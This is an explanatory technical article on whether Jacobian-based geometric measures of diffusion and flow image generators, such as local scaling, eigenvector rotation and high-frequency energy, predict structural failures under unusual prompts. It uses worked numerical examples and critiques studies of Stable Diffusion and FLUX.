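# Whether the latent geometry of image generators predicts out-of-distribution failure, and whether the signal holds across diffusion architectures

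## What is an image generator's latent space, and what counts as out-of-distribution failure?

A text-to-image generator is a set of neural networks that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Many current generators belong to two closely related families, diffusion models and flow models. Both start from an array of random numbers and change it in steps until it encodes an image. To save computation, most of them take these steps on a compressed version of the picture called the latent. The latent space is the set of all possible latents. Some researchers study the geometry of this process, meaning how strongly and how smoothly the picture changes when the numbers behind it change slightly. They hope to use unusual geometry to detect when a generator has drawn something wrong.

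### From noise to picture

An autoencoder compresses pictures using a pair of networks, an encoder that shrinks the picture and a decoder that rebuilds it. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes the autoencoder in Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator from Stability AI. The encoder divides height and width by 8 and keeps 16 numbers, called channels, at each remaining position. This reduces a colour picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels from about 3.1 million numbers to a latent of about 262,000 (128 × 128 × 16).

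Training uses these latents. The developers take the latent of a real picture, x₀, draw an array of random noise of the same size, ε, and mix the two in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

z_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean latent, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, t and an encoding of the caption. It learns to predict the velocity ε − x₀, which is how fast and in which direction the mixture moves as t grows. For example, if one number in the array has a clean value of 2 and a noise value of −1, the mixture at t = 0.5 is 0.5 and the velocity is −3. Moving back to t = 0 adds 1.5 and recovers the clean value of 2.

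Generation runs in the same backward direction, but with no real picture at the end of the path. The program draws fresh noise, computes a velocity, moves the array a short way, and repeats until t reaches 0. A single long step from pure noise would produce a blur, because the same noisy array could have come from many different pictures and the network can at best predict the average of their velocities. As the array takes shape, fewer pictures remain compatible with it and the prediction sharpens. Black Forest Labs uses 50 steps in the example code for its FLUX.1 [dev] model. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo needs only four, according to Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, because the company distilled it, which means training a fast model to reproduce the results of a slow one. Many samplers also apply guidance at each step: they compute the prediction with and without the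 prompt and exaggerate the difference. After the last step, the decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

Older diffusion models typically predict the noise rather than the velocity, and mix picture and noise along a curved path. Diffusion and flow matching differ less than their names suggest. Black Forest Labs (2024) describes flow matching, which FLUX.1 uses, as a general method that includes diffusion as a special case, and *ConceptAttention* (2025) calls both kinds of model diffusion models for convenience.

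If the sampler adds no randomness after the starting noise, then for a fixed prompt, number of steps and guidance strength, the image depends only on that noise. The function from starting noise to image is the noise-to-image map. The geometric measures describe this function, or part of it, near one point, usually through its Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output value changes with each input value.

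### The spaces that people call latent

The word "latent" has spread well beyond the compressed picture. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, goes through the candidates in a diffusion model. Counting the compressed picture twice, once during the process and once at its end, there are five:

- the starting noise, which has the same shape as the latent but contains no picture yet;
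- the intermediate latent, half noise and half picture, which changes at every step;
- the final latent, which goes to the decoder;
- the hidden activations, the numbers inside the network's layers, with a new set at every step;
- the text embedding, the numerical form of the prompt.

Schaerf checks the candidates for properties that people tend to assume a latent space has, such as whether every point gives a sensible image and whether neighbouring points give similar ones. Starting noise passes the first test, since any normally distributed draw yields a reasonable picture. It only partly passes the second, because small changes produce similar pictures up to a point, after which the output jumps to a completely different one. Schaerf judges from example images and gives no failure rates, but the examples show that some abrupt changes occur under ordinary prompts too. The final latent does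 badly on these tests, and Schaerf calls its relevance to the image arbitrary. That is hard to accept as worded, because the decoder receives only the final latent, so the picture depends on it entirely, however poorly organised the space around it may be.

Schaerf studied the hidden activations by generating two images in parallel and inserting the activations of one into the other, layer by layer. Some layers controlled the picture's structure, others its content, and others its colours and surface detail. The positions of these layers differed between models. No single layer fixed the whole image, so a study that measures only one hidden layer misses some of what determines the result.

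A geometric measurement means little unless we know the input and output of the map it describes. *Geometric Decoupling* (Liang, Chen and Lai, 2026), a central study of geometry under strange prompts, uses two different maps. It defines its Jacobian measures for a generator that takes a "latent code" to an image, but its interpolation test follows the path from starting noise to final latent. Only the first map includes any stretching the decoder adds.

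### U-Nets and transformers

The network that makes the prediction at each step comes in several designs. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2 and XL use a U-Net, a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring positions with small filters. Its layers shrink the array to a narrow middle, the bottleneck, and then expand it again. Skip connections carry information directly from the shrinking half to the expanding half, so much of it bypasses the bottleneck. The prompt enters by cross-attention, which lets each image position draw on the words. The image does not alter the representation of the text.

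A diffusion transformer (DiT) cuts the latent into patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers. In every layer, attention lets each token use information from all the others, however far apart they are in the picture. According to *DiTailed* (2026), the original DiT showed that a standard transformer could replace the U-Net. That model generated images from class labels. PixArt-α, a later text-to-image model, added cross-attention to the prompt.

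Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 use the multimodal diffusion transformer (MMDiT). Each patch covers 2 × 2 positions of the latent, so a 1024 × 1024 image becomes 4,096 image tokens, which join the text tokens in one sequence. Image and text tokens have separate weights but share an attention operation, so the text representation changes along with the image representation. *Seg4Diff* (2025) divides this attention into four parts: image to image, image to text, text to image and text to text. When Esser and colleagues trained competing designs on the same data, MMDiT beat the plain DiT, the cross-attention version and a hybrid of U-Net and transformer on validation loss and on two measures of image quality and prompt match. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has 8.1 billion parameters and Medium has 2.5 billion. Medium uses a modified design, MMDiT-X, which has dual attention blocks in the first 12 layers,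 according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium*.

FLUX.1 is a hybrid DiT with 12 billion parameters. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model starts with double-stream blocks, which keep separate weights for text and image, as MMDiT does. It then joins the two sequences and passes them through 38 single-stream blocks, which use the same weights for both. Finally, it discards the text tokens and decodes the image tokens.

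These models differ in much more than network design. The early Stable Diffusion models predict noise, whereas Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 are flow models. The open FLUX.1 [dev] is also guidance-distilled, meaning it was trained to reproduce the guided output of a larger pipeline in a single prediction. The autoencoders also differ in quality. Batifol and colleagues compressed and rebuilt 4,096 photographs with each one and measured fidelity in decibels, where higher is better. The original Stable Diffusion autoencoder scored 25.0, Stable Diffusion XL's 25.9, Stable Diffusion 3's 29.6 and FLUX.1's 31.1. A difference in geometry between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1 could come from any of these changes.

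### Four things called out-of-distribution

A sample is out of distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source than the model's training data. For image generators, the term has come to have four distinct uses.

The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) can describe a prompt. Liang and colleagues define an OOD prompt as a photorealistic description that gives an everyday subject a feature incompatible with its structure or behaviour, such as a chicken with teeth or a penguin flying high in the sky. This definition is based on physical plausibility, without a search of the training captions, so some of these prompts may be closer to the training data than they appear. An unusual prompt also does not always cause failure. Esser and colleagues showcase their model with several images, including one of a creature that is half waffle and half hippopotamus.

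The term can also describe an image that is unlike the training data, such as an X-ray shown to a model trained only on holiday photographs, or an image with broken structure. The more exact term for broken structure is *structural hallucination*. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives six-fingered hands and misaligned eyes as examples. These errors occur with ordinary prompts.

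Finally, people sometimes count an image as OOD because it doesn't match the prompt, but this also happens with ordinary requests. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the requested objects appear as described, the best Stable Diffusion 3 model scored 0.99 for single objects but 0.33 for placing two objects in the correct relative position.

The four properties come apart in practice, as a few cases show.

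| Case | Unusual prompt | Image unlike training data | Broken structure | Ignores prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flying penguin, cleanly drawn | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| "Water flowing upwards", drawn as ordinary water | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A portrait with a six-fingered hand | No | In one detail | Yes | No |
| A cup left of a plate, drawn on its right | No | No | No | Yes |

The useful definition of failure covers the last two columns, where the picture either breaks the structure of the thing it depicts or does not show what the user asked for. The cleanly drawn penguin is a success. The water example comes from Liang and colleagues, who found that their model's learned physics often overrode such prompts and produced a realistic scene. They report that the geometry stays stable in these cases, and they describe their metric as a detector of "*realized* structural failure".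 A user who wanted the water to flow upwards would still call the result a failure, but by Liang and colleagues' account this geometry does not predict it.

Judging an image that someone supplies differs from judging the model's own output. Most older work on out-of-distribution detection judges supplied images, by estimating how probable an image is under a learned distribution or how badly a model reconstructs it. A generator's own output is harder to judge in one respect, because the model produced the image and may assign it a high probability even if a hand has the wrong number of fingers. It is easier in another respect, because the developer has the prompt, the starting noise and every intermediate state, and can rerun the process with small changes. Geometric measures depend on that access, so good results on supplied images are weak evidence that a method can catch a generator's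 own mistakes, and the reverse is also true.

### Why models fail where data are thin

One cause of failure is that the network has to make predictions in regions where it had few or no training examples. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires et al., 2026) isolates this cause in a setting where the right answer is known exactly. A diffusion model is trained on a base distribution P₀ and two variations of it, P₁ and P₂, then used to generate a combination it never trained on, P₁·P₂/P₀. The base might be an empty room, the variations a room with a couch and a room with a painting, and the combination a room with both. Diffusion models learn the score, the direction in which probability rises fastest. Multiplying distributions corresponds to adding their scores, and dividing corresponds to subtracting them, so one can try to sample the combination without new training by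 adding the scores of the two variations and subtracting the score of the base.

In the simplest experiment, each distribution is a two-dimensional Gaussian. The base has a variance of 1 in both directions. One variation has a variance of 10 horizontally and the other has a variance of 10 vertically, so the correct combination has a variance of 10 in both directions. A point 3.2 units from the centre along each axis is typical of the combination, but in every training distribution it lies more than three standard deviations from the centre in at least one direction.

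Adding scores is exactly valid in this case, so errors in the learned scores account for the gap between the model and the ideal. With 10,000 training samples, the distance between generated and correct points was 0.395 with the learned scores and 0.112 with the exact scores. In a control experiment, where the combination fell inside the training data, the distances were 0.075 and 0.035. The two targets differ in width, so their distances are not directly comparable. Relative to the exact scores, the learned scores made the error 3.5 times as large outside the training data and 2.1 times as large inside it.

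The gap grew much wider when the researchers added Feynman-Kac correction, a method that runs many samples in parallel and repeatedly copies those with the highest computed weights. With 256 samples, the distance outside the training data rose to 2.82, about 25 times the figure for exact scores, but it barely changed inside the training data. The weights come from the same faulty scores, so the method kept selecting for the errors.

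Soiffer and colleagues then repeat the experiment with pictures of rooms. When the combination lies outside the training data, couches and coffee tables never appear together in the samples they show, and the objects warp badly. The warping is good evidence of the same problem. The lack of rooms with both objects is weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because even a perfect model would rarely generate them. Such rooms make up about 1.7 percent of each training distribution, and the formula P₁·P₂/P₀ then gives them a weight of 0.017, against 0.95 each for rooms with only a couch and rooms with only a table.

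How far this carries over to Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX.1 is uncertain. The experiments used "vanilla" conditional diffusion models, and Soiffer and colleagues suggest that models with learned latent representations might do better. A commercial generator also takes "a flying penguin" as one prompt rather than adding separate scores for penguins and flight. Despite the difference in scale, I think any learned score is least reliable where training examples were rarest. This is only one of several explanations. Another, mode interpolation, attributes some impossible images to blending between distinct groups of training examples.

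### Two ways to score a warning sign

Studies of latent geometry mostly report their results as a Spearman correlation or an AUROC, and the two answer different questions.

Spearman correlation measures how closely two quantities put the same items in the same order. Suppose five images have sensitivities of 1.2, 1.5, 2.0, 2.4 and 9.0, and fine-detail amounts of 10, 14, 12, 20 and 21. The ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for sensitivity and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 for detail. Two images differ by one rank each, so the squared differences sum to 2. The formula is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)), which for n = 5 gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A value of 1 means identical order, 0 means no consistent relation, and −1 means reversed order. The outlying 9.0 has no special influence because only its rank counts. The correlation is calculated over a group of images, so a drop under strange prompts cannot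 by itself flag a particular image.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to scores for individual images. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen normal image. Suppose three failed images score 9, 6 and 3, and four normal ones score 7, 4, 2 and 1. The 9 is higher than all four normal scores, the 6 is higher than three and the 3 is higher than two. The failed image therefore scores higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0.2 means that failures usually score lower than normal images, and reversing the score would give 0.8.

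AUROC does not account for how rare failures are. A threshold might catch 80 percent of failures and wrongly flag 25 percent of normal images. If half of all images fail, about three in four flags are correct, but if one in a hundred fails, only about one in thirty is. AUROC also depends on what the researchers labelled as a failure. If they gave that label to every image from an unusual prompt, AUROC measures how well the score distinguishes unusual prompts from ordinary ones, and even the cleanly drawn penguin counts as a failure.

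## How is the geometry of the noise-to-image map measured, and what can it mean?

Near any starting point, a small change in the noise changes the image by approximately that change multiplied by a matrix, the Jacobian J. Doubling the change in the noise roughly doubles the change in the image, and the effects of two small changes roughly add. J has one row for each output number and one column for each input number. The approximation holds only close to the starting point, so researchers measure both J and how quickly it changes from one point to the next.

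### Stretching and sensitive directions

In a map with two inputs and two outputs, a small step to the right from some point might move the output three times as far as the input, while a small step up moves it half as far. A tiny circle of inputs around that point then becomes an ellipse three times as wide as the circle and half as tall. The stretching factors, 3 and 0.5, are the singular values of the Jacobian, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on from largest to smallest. Each has a corresponding input direction. The output is most sensitive to steps along V₁, the direction for σ₁, which here points to the right.

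If d is a small step in the input, the squared length of the resulting step in the output is dᵀJᵀJd, where JᵀJ is the Jacobian's transpose times the Jacobian. Mathematicians call JᵀJ the pullback metric because it measures steps in the input by the distance they produce in the output. Its eigenvectors are the input directions just described, and its eigenvalues, λ, are the squared singular values, here 9 and 0.25.

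For a real generator the full matrix is far too large. The Jacobian from starting noise to final latent for a 1024 × 1024 picture in Stable Diffusion 3.5 has 262,144 rows and as many columns, or about 69 billion entries. Liang and colleagues therefore choose a small number P of random directions at right angles to one another, w₁ to w_P. They run the generator G once from the original point z and once from each nudged point, and divide the change by the step size h:

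J·wᵢ ≈ (G(z + h·wᵢ) − G(z)) / h

In the small example, a nudge of 0.01 to the right moves the output by 0.03, a ratio of 3. The P results form the columns of a thin matrix, J_sub. The product A = J_subᵀJ_sub is only P × P, so its eigenvalues are easy to compute.

The step size h must be large enough that rounding errors don't swamp the difference between the two runs, but small enough that the result still describes the slope at the point. If one of the abrupt jumps between pictures that Schaerf found falls between the two runs, the jump shows up as an enormous slope.

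The random subspace also limits what V₁ means. On average, 100 random directions capture only 100/262,144, or 0.04 percent, of the squared length of any particular direction in the latent. V₁ is the most sensitive direction within the sample, and the generator probably has far more sensitive ones outside it. Liang and colleagues justify their focus on V₁ by showing that its eigenvalue makes up 58 to 60 percent of the total, but that total covers only the sampled subspace.

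*What Secrets Do Your Manifolds Hold?* (Humayun, Amara and colleagues, 2025) reduces the output instead of the input by multiplying the Jacobian by a fixed random matrix with 120 rows, which replaces the pixels with 120 random mixtures of pixels. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (Rao, Qu and Moyer, 2025) estimates the 20 largest singular values of the whole Jacobian without storing the matrix. It multiplies test vectors by the Jacobian and its transpose several times, and each pass strengthens the most sensitive directions.

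### Local scaling and local rank

Local scaling (LS) is the sum of the logarithms of the nonzero singular values:

LS = Σ log σᵢ = ½ Σ log λᵢ

In the example, LS = ln 3 + ln 0.5 = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405, because a small patch grows to 1.5 times its area. A negative LS means the map shrinks volume. But the zero point depends on the units. Recording pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 adds ln 255, about 5.5, to LS for every direction in the sum. LS values are comparable only if they are based on the same units and the same way of choosing directions.

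A map with singular values 1.5 and 1 has the same LS as one with 3 and 0.5, although it stretches much more evenly. Humayun and colleagues capture this difference with local rank, ν. They divide each singular value by the sum of them all, giving shares αᵢ, and take the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

ν = exp(−Σ αᵢ log αᵢ)

For stretch factors of 3 and 0.5, the shares are 0.857 and 0.143, and the local rank is 1.51, which is close to the area factor only by coincidence. For stretch factors of 1.5 and 1, the local rank is 1.96. It reaches 2 when both directions stretch equally and approaches 1 as one direction accounts for nearly all the stretching. Local rank is a soft count of the directions that contribute substantially, related to local intrinsic dimension but computed differently.

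### Two quantities called local complexity

LS and local rank describe the Jacobian at one point. Local complexity (LC) describes how unsmooth the map is around that point, and the main studies define it in incompatible ways.

Humayun and colleagues start from networks built from linear operations and simple kinked functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides its input space into regions. The map is exactly linear inside each region, apart from a constant shift, and the Jacobian changes abruptly at the border. Their LC is the number of regions that overlap a small neighbourhood of the point. Counting regions is impractical in a large network, so they count the kinks that cross the neighbourhood instead. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses smooth functions instead of ReLU, so it has no exact regions and the count is an approximation.

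Liang and colleagues measure how fast the most sensitive direction turns. They move to nearby points z′, find V₁ again and average

LC = ‖V₁(z) − V₁(z′)‖ / ‖z − z′‖

Suppose V₁ has length 1 and turns by 10 degrees over a step of 0.1. The tips of the old and new vectors are 2 sin 5° ≈ 0.174 apart, so LC ≈ 0.174/0.1 = 1.74. A 5-degree turn gives about half that, 0.87. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, because V₁ and −V₁ describe the same axis, so a program has to match the signs before it subtracts. Otherwise a direction that has not moved can give a distance of 2.

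Liang and colleagues present their LC as following the earlier work, but either quantity can be high while the other is low. If a map always stretches most to the right, by a factor that switches between 2 and 3 at a series of closely spaced borders, the region count is high but the rotation is zero. If a map has a single border, across which the direction of greatest stretch turns from right to up, a neighbourhood spanning that border contains only two regions, but the rotation is as large as it can be. Evidence that one kind of LC relates to image quality is therefore not evidence that the other does.

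The rotation version of LC can also be high where the map barely bends. If σ₁ and σ₂ are almost equal, the ellipse is nearly a circle and its long axis is poorly defined. Suppose the metric's off-diagonal entries are 0 at one point and 0.5 at a neighbouring point, while its diagonal entries stay the same. If the singular values at the first point are 3 and 0.5, V₁ turns by about 3.3 degrees. If they are 3 and 2.9, it turns by about 30 degrees. A high LC may therefore mean that the map bends sharply, or only that σ₁ and σ₂ are nearly equal.

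### The isolation score

Liang and colleagues address the competition between directions with a spectral isolation score (SIS). It compares V₁ at one point with all the eigenvectors v₁′, v₂′, …, v_P′ at a neighbouring point, using the absolute cosine of each angle:

SIS = |cos(V₁, v₁′)| / Σ |cos(V₁, v_k′)|, summed over k = 2 to P

The score is high when V₁ stays close to its old axis and has only small components along the others. In two dimensions the sum has one term, so a 10-degree turn gives a score of cos 10° / sin 10° ≈ 5.7, and a 5-degree turn gives about 11.4.

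Halving the turn halves LC and doubles the isolation score. In two dimensions, with a fixed step, each number determines the other, and one rises as the other falls. In more dimensions, the score can change while LC stays the same, because the score also depends on how the leak is spread across the other axes. If V₁ turns by 10 degrees in a ten-dimensional subspace and leaks equally into the nine other axes, LC is still 1.74 but the score drops to 1.9. LC and the score could rise together only if the leak became concentrated in fewer axes.

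The theoretical support for the score comes from the Davis–Kahan theorem, which bounds how far eigenvectors rotate when a matrix changes. To a first approximation, the leak into axis k equals a term for the change in the metric between the two points, divided by the gap λ₁ − λ_k. The leak can therefore shrink because the gap widens or because the metric changes less, so a higher score does not prove a wider gap, although Liang and colleagues conclude that it does. Their eigenvalue measurements do not show a widening either. The top direction's share was 59.9 percent for ordinary prompts and 57.8 percent for strange ones, a small difference compared with the spread of about 13 points in each group.

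### Fine detail in the change

The remaining measure concerns what the sensitive direction does to the picture. Multiplying J_sub by V₁ gives P₁, a "change image" that records how much each pixel would change if the latent moved along V₁. Projected high-frequency energy (PHFE) is the amount of fine detail in this change image:

PHFE = Var(∇²P₁)

The Laplacian, ∇², compares each pixel with its immediate neighbours, and Var is the variance of the results over the image. If moving along V₁ brightens every pixel by the same amount, the Laplacian is zero everywhere and so is PHFE. If moving along V₁ brightens and darkens pixels by 1 in a chequerboard pattern, the standard Laplacian gives values of plus and minus 8, with a variance of 64. Even a detailed photograph of gravel can therefore have a low PHFE if its most sensitive direction only changes the lighting.

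Liang and colleagues use PHFE to judge whether rotation is useful. When LC and PHFE rise together across a set of images, they interpret the rotation as necessary for encoding detail. When the correlation disappears, they call the rotation wasted. This is an interpretation, because a correlation across images cannot show that rotating V₁ produces the detail in any of them.

PHFE also overlaps with LS by construction, because both depend on the largest singular value, σ₁. The change image has length σ₁, so PHFE equals σ₁² times the roughness of the change image scaled to length 1, and LS contains log σ₁. When σ₁ varies from picture to picture, both measures rise and fall with it, even if the character of the detail stays the same. Some of the correlation between LS and PHFE is therefore arithmetic and doesn't reflect how the model encodes detail.

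### Local scaling as a likelihood

LS has a second reading, in terms of probability. If a map spreads a patch of noise over 1.5 times its original area, the same probability covers more ground and its density falls by a factor of 1.5. The change-of-variables formula expresses this for any smooth map that never sends two inputs to the same output:

p(x) = p(z) / √det(JᵀJ)

Here z is the noise, x = G(z) is the output, and det is the determinant, which equals the product of the eigenvalues. Its square root is the product of the singular values, and the logarithm of that product is LS. Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

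−log p(x) = −log p(z) + LS(z)

With a noise density of 1 everywhere, the output density in the two-dimensional example is 1/1.5 ≈ 0.667. Its negative logarithm is 0.405, the same as LS.

Humayun and colleagues assume a uniform density in the latent space. This makes the first term on the right, the prior term, constant, so a higher LS always means a less likely output. They confirmed this on a toy map from a plane to a curved surface, where samples were sparse wherever the scaling was high. Real generators start from Gaussian noise, for which the prior term is half the squared length of z plus a constant. When z has 262,144 numbers, half its squared length averages about 131,000, with a standard deviation of about 360. That variation is small relative to the average, but a correct likelihood has to include it. The formula also needs every singular value, so an LS computed from 20 or 120 directions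 is at best a proxy.

Even if LS is roughly a negative log-likelihood, failed or unfamiliar pictures may not have high LS, because a model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar pictures than to familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, an invertible network with an exact likelihood, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on new CIFAR-10 pictures and on photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. The CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower number means a more likely picture. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the log-likelihood of the house numbers was on average about 3,300 bits higher per picture.

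Nalisnick and colleagues split the likelihood into its two terms. The prior term was slightly lower for the house numbers, roughly as hoped, but the volume term more than reversed the ranking. The generator stretched space less around the house numbers, so LS alone would have rated them as the more normal pictures. Volume is not the whole explanation, because house numbers still got the higher likelihood when the researchers trained a version of Glow whose volume change is the same for every picture. They also found the effect in two other kinds of generative model. However, a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

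Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the problem to visual complexity. In one experiment, as described in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they started with random noise and repeatedly averaged neighbouring pixels. As the picture became simpler, the model assigned it a higher likelihood. They then corrected the likelihood for complexity, which they measured by the picture's size after ordinary compression. The corrected score matched or beat existing methods of detecting foreign pictures on a wide range of datasets. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the bias towards simple pictures in rectified flow models, which include Stable Diffusion 3.5.

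Fine detail seems to have a similar influence on the LS of image decoders. Humayun and colleagues found that blurring photographs lowered the LS of Stable Diffusion's decoder and that adding noise raised it. Rao and colleagues found that the decoder's log-volume correlated with the amount of fine detail in each picture at 0.72 for CIFAR-10 and 0.64 for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For CelebA, a set of aligned portraits, the correlation was −0.29, so fine detail is not the only influence. Still, a six-fingered hand against a plain wall could easily have a lower LS than a flawless picture of a forest. Anyone proposing LS as a warning sign needs to show that it adds information beyond a simple measure of visual complexity.

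### Why shortest paths lead nowhere new

Another objection concerns the pullback metric itself, which researchers have used in older generative models to define distances between latents and to find geodesics, the shortest paths between them. They hoped these paths would pass through realistic pictures, so that a cat would turn into a dog through a series of plausible animals. In *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models*, Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues (2025) prove that this cannot work for a diffusion model with a deterministic sampler.

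Running the sampler from every point on a path through the starting noise traces a second path through the outputs. By the chain rule, the length of the noise path under the pullback metric equals the ordinary length of the output path. The shortest path between two outputs is a straight line. An ideal deterministic sampler is a one-to-one map between two spaces of equal dimension, so every point on that line comes from exactly one starting noise. Those noises form a path, and no other path between the same endpoints can be shorter. The geodesic between an image of a cat and an image of a dog is therefore always a plain cross-fade, with a half-transparent cat over a half-transparent dog in the middle.

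The equal dimensions are essential. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the older type of model for which the method worked, a small latent space maps to a thin curved surface inside the much larger space of pixels. The straight line between two pictures leaves that surface and passes through points that no latent produces, so the shortest available path has to curve along the surface.

Karczewski and colleagues conclude that the pullback metric carries no meaningful geometric information in standard diffusion models. They are right about distances and geodesics, because the pullback distance between two noises is the straight-line distance between their outputs. But their proof does not make JᵀJ the same everywhere. The sampler can still stretch some neighbourhoods more than others, and V₁ can still change direction between them. The objection therefore does not rule out LS, PHFE or either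 version of LC. It also does not rule out Liang and colleagues' interpolation test, which compares the length of a path through final latents with the straight-line distance between its ends. The theorem makes that comparison easier to interpret, because the straight-line distance is the shortest length any path could have.

The word "curvature" is less apt. Liang and colleagues describe LC as the curvature of the manifold, the surface of pictures that the model can produce. But under the theorem's assumptions, the final latents fill their whole space, which is flat. LC measures how the sampler bends the grid of noise coordinates as it maps noise to latents. The decoder then turns each latent's 262,144 numbers into about 3.1 million pixel values, so the pictures do form a curved surface in pixel space, but the decoder alone determines its shape. Changing the prompt changes which noise leads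 to which point on the surface, but not the surface itself.

### A metric for what the noise could become

Karczewski and colleagues propose replacing the deterministic sampler with a random one. Starting from a partly noisy latent x_t, a random sampler can end at many different clean outputs x₀, some more probable than others. The Fisher–Rao metric measures how much this distribution, p(x₀ | x_t), changes when x_t changes slightly.

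For example, suppose a noisy latent is equally likely to become a cat or a dog. A small change to the latent moves the odds to 51 to 49, and a change about ten times as large moves them to 60 to 40. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, is 0.0002 in the first case and 0.0204 in the second. It grows roughly with the square of the change, as a squared length does, and the Fisher–Rao metric is the matrix that describes this growth for small steps.

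At the very start of sampling the metric fails, because pure noise contains almost no information about where a random sampler will end. The distribution is nearly the same for every starting point, so every distance is close to zero. Karczewski and colleagues solve this by treating the noise level as an extra coordinate. A point in their "spacetime" is a pair (x_t, t), and a path can move between noise levels as well as between latents. They also show that the distributions belong to a well-understood class, the exponential family. This lets them approximate the energy of a path (a quantity that the shortest path minimises) from N points along it:

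energy ≈ (N − 1)/2 · Σ (η_{n+1} − η_n) · (μ_{n+1} − μ_n)

The vector η depends only on x_t and the noise level. The vector μ contains the expected clean output and its expected squared length, both of which the denoising network can supply. This means there is no need to run the sampler for every point on the path.

The shortest path between two clean pictures now adds just enough noise to erase what is specific to one of them, then removes noise to bring in what is specific to the other. Karczewski and colleagues call its length the Diffusion Edit Distance. They computed it for 200 pairs of ImageNet pictures, 20 from each of ten classes. It had a correlation of about −0.07 with LPIPS, a measure designed to approximate human judgements of similarity, and 0.53 with SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. This is a sounder way to define distance, but it is slow to compute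 and numerically unstable between almost clean latents. The researchers applied it to image comparison and to the paths that molecules take between stable shapes, but did not test whether it predicts failed pictures.

### Sensitivity in pixels and sensitivity in meaning

LS and PHFE weight every pixel equally, unlike people judging an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening a whole 1024 × 1024 greyscale picture by 0.05 gives a sum of squared changes of about 2,620. Adding an extra finger that covers 2,000 pixels and changes each by 0.5 gives only 500. The harmless brightening is therefore about five times as large as the change that ruins the hand, by the measure that underlies the Jacobian.

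*Determinism of Randomness* (Yan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap mathematically. It follows the sampler with a second map, which takes a picture to its meaning. In practice, the meaning is a list of features from a network such as CLIP, which gives similar lists to pictures with similar content. The sampler is locally one-to-one, so two nearby noises give different pictures, but the map to meaning is many-to-one, since many different pictures show a brown dog on grass. The pullback metric of the combined map is therefore zero in many directions. To a first approximation, moving the noise in these directions changes the picture but not its meaning.

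Simple counting supports this. If the list has about 1,000 features, the combined Jacobian has at most 1,000 nonzero singular values, so more than 99 percent of the 262,144 independent directions in the noise leave the features unchanged to first order. But counting cannot establish whether the features record meaning well. If the list ignored the number of fingers, for example, a normal hand and a six-fingered one would have the same feature values.

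Yan and colleagues also tested how much the remaining sensitivity varies with direction. They took the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt at a very noisy stage, and turned the starting noise slightly towards it. They then turned the noise by the same amount in 32 random directions. The prompt-related direction moved the features 2.1 times as far as the average random direction in FLUX, 2.0 times in Stable Diffusion XL and 2.5 times in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It also moved them further than any of the random directions did. This is good evidence that equal-sized changes to the noise can have unequal effects on meaning.

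They also report that over 96 percent of the prompt-related direction's squared length lies within the 16 most meaning-sensitive directions. This figure was bound to be high, because they estimated those 16 directions from the responses to the 32 random directions and the prompt-related one, which had produced the largest response.

V₁ computed in pixel space may therefore correspond to almost no change in meaning. A sharp turn in V₁ could reflect a change from one background texture to another, while an anatomical error lies in a direction with a small singular value that the measurement barely detects. Liang and colleagues' method has no step to separate texture changes from anatomical errors.

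### Measuring the decoder or the whole sampler

Studies that use the same formula may apply it to different maps, as the methods described so far show.

| Study | Map | Directions used | Main quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Latent code to image | Random input directions | LS, LC as rotation, PHFE, isolation score |
| Humayun and colleagues | Mostly the decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 120 random mixtures of outputs | LS, local rank, LC as a region count |
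| Rao and colleagues | Decoder | 20 largest singular values | Log-volume, the same idea as LS |
| Yan and colleagues | Starting noise to features | One prompt-related and 32 random directions | Change in features |

The decoder receives only the final latent, so its Jacobian at a given latent does not depend on the prompt or the number of sampling steps. The sampler's Jacobian depends on both. A decoder measurement can therefore reveal a problem only if it is detectable in the final latent, whereas a sampler measurement might also detect that slightly different noise would have produced a very different latent.

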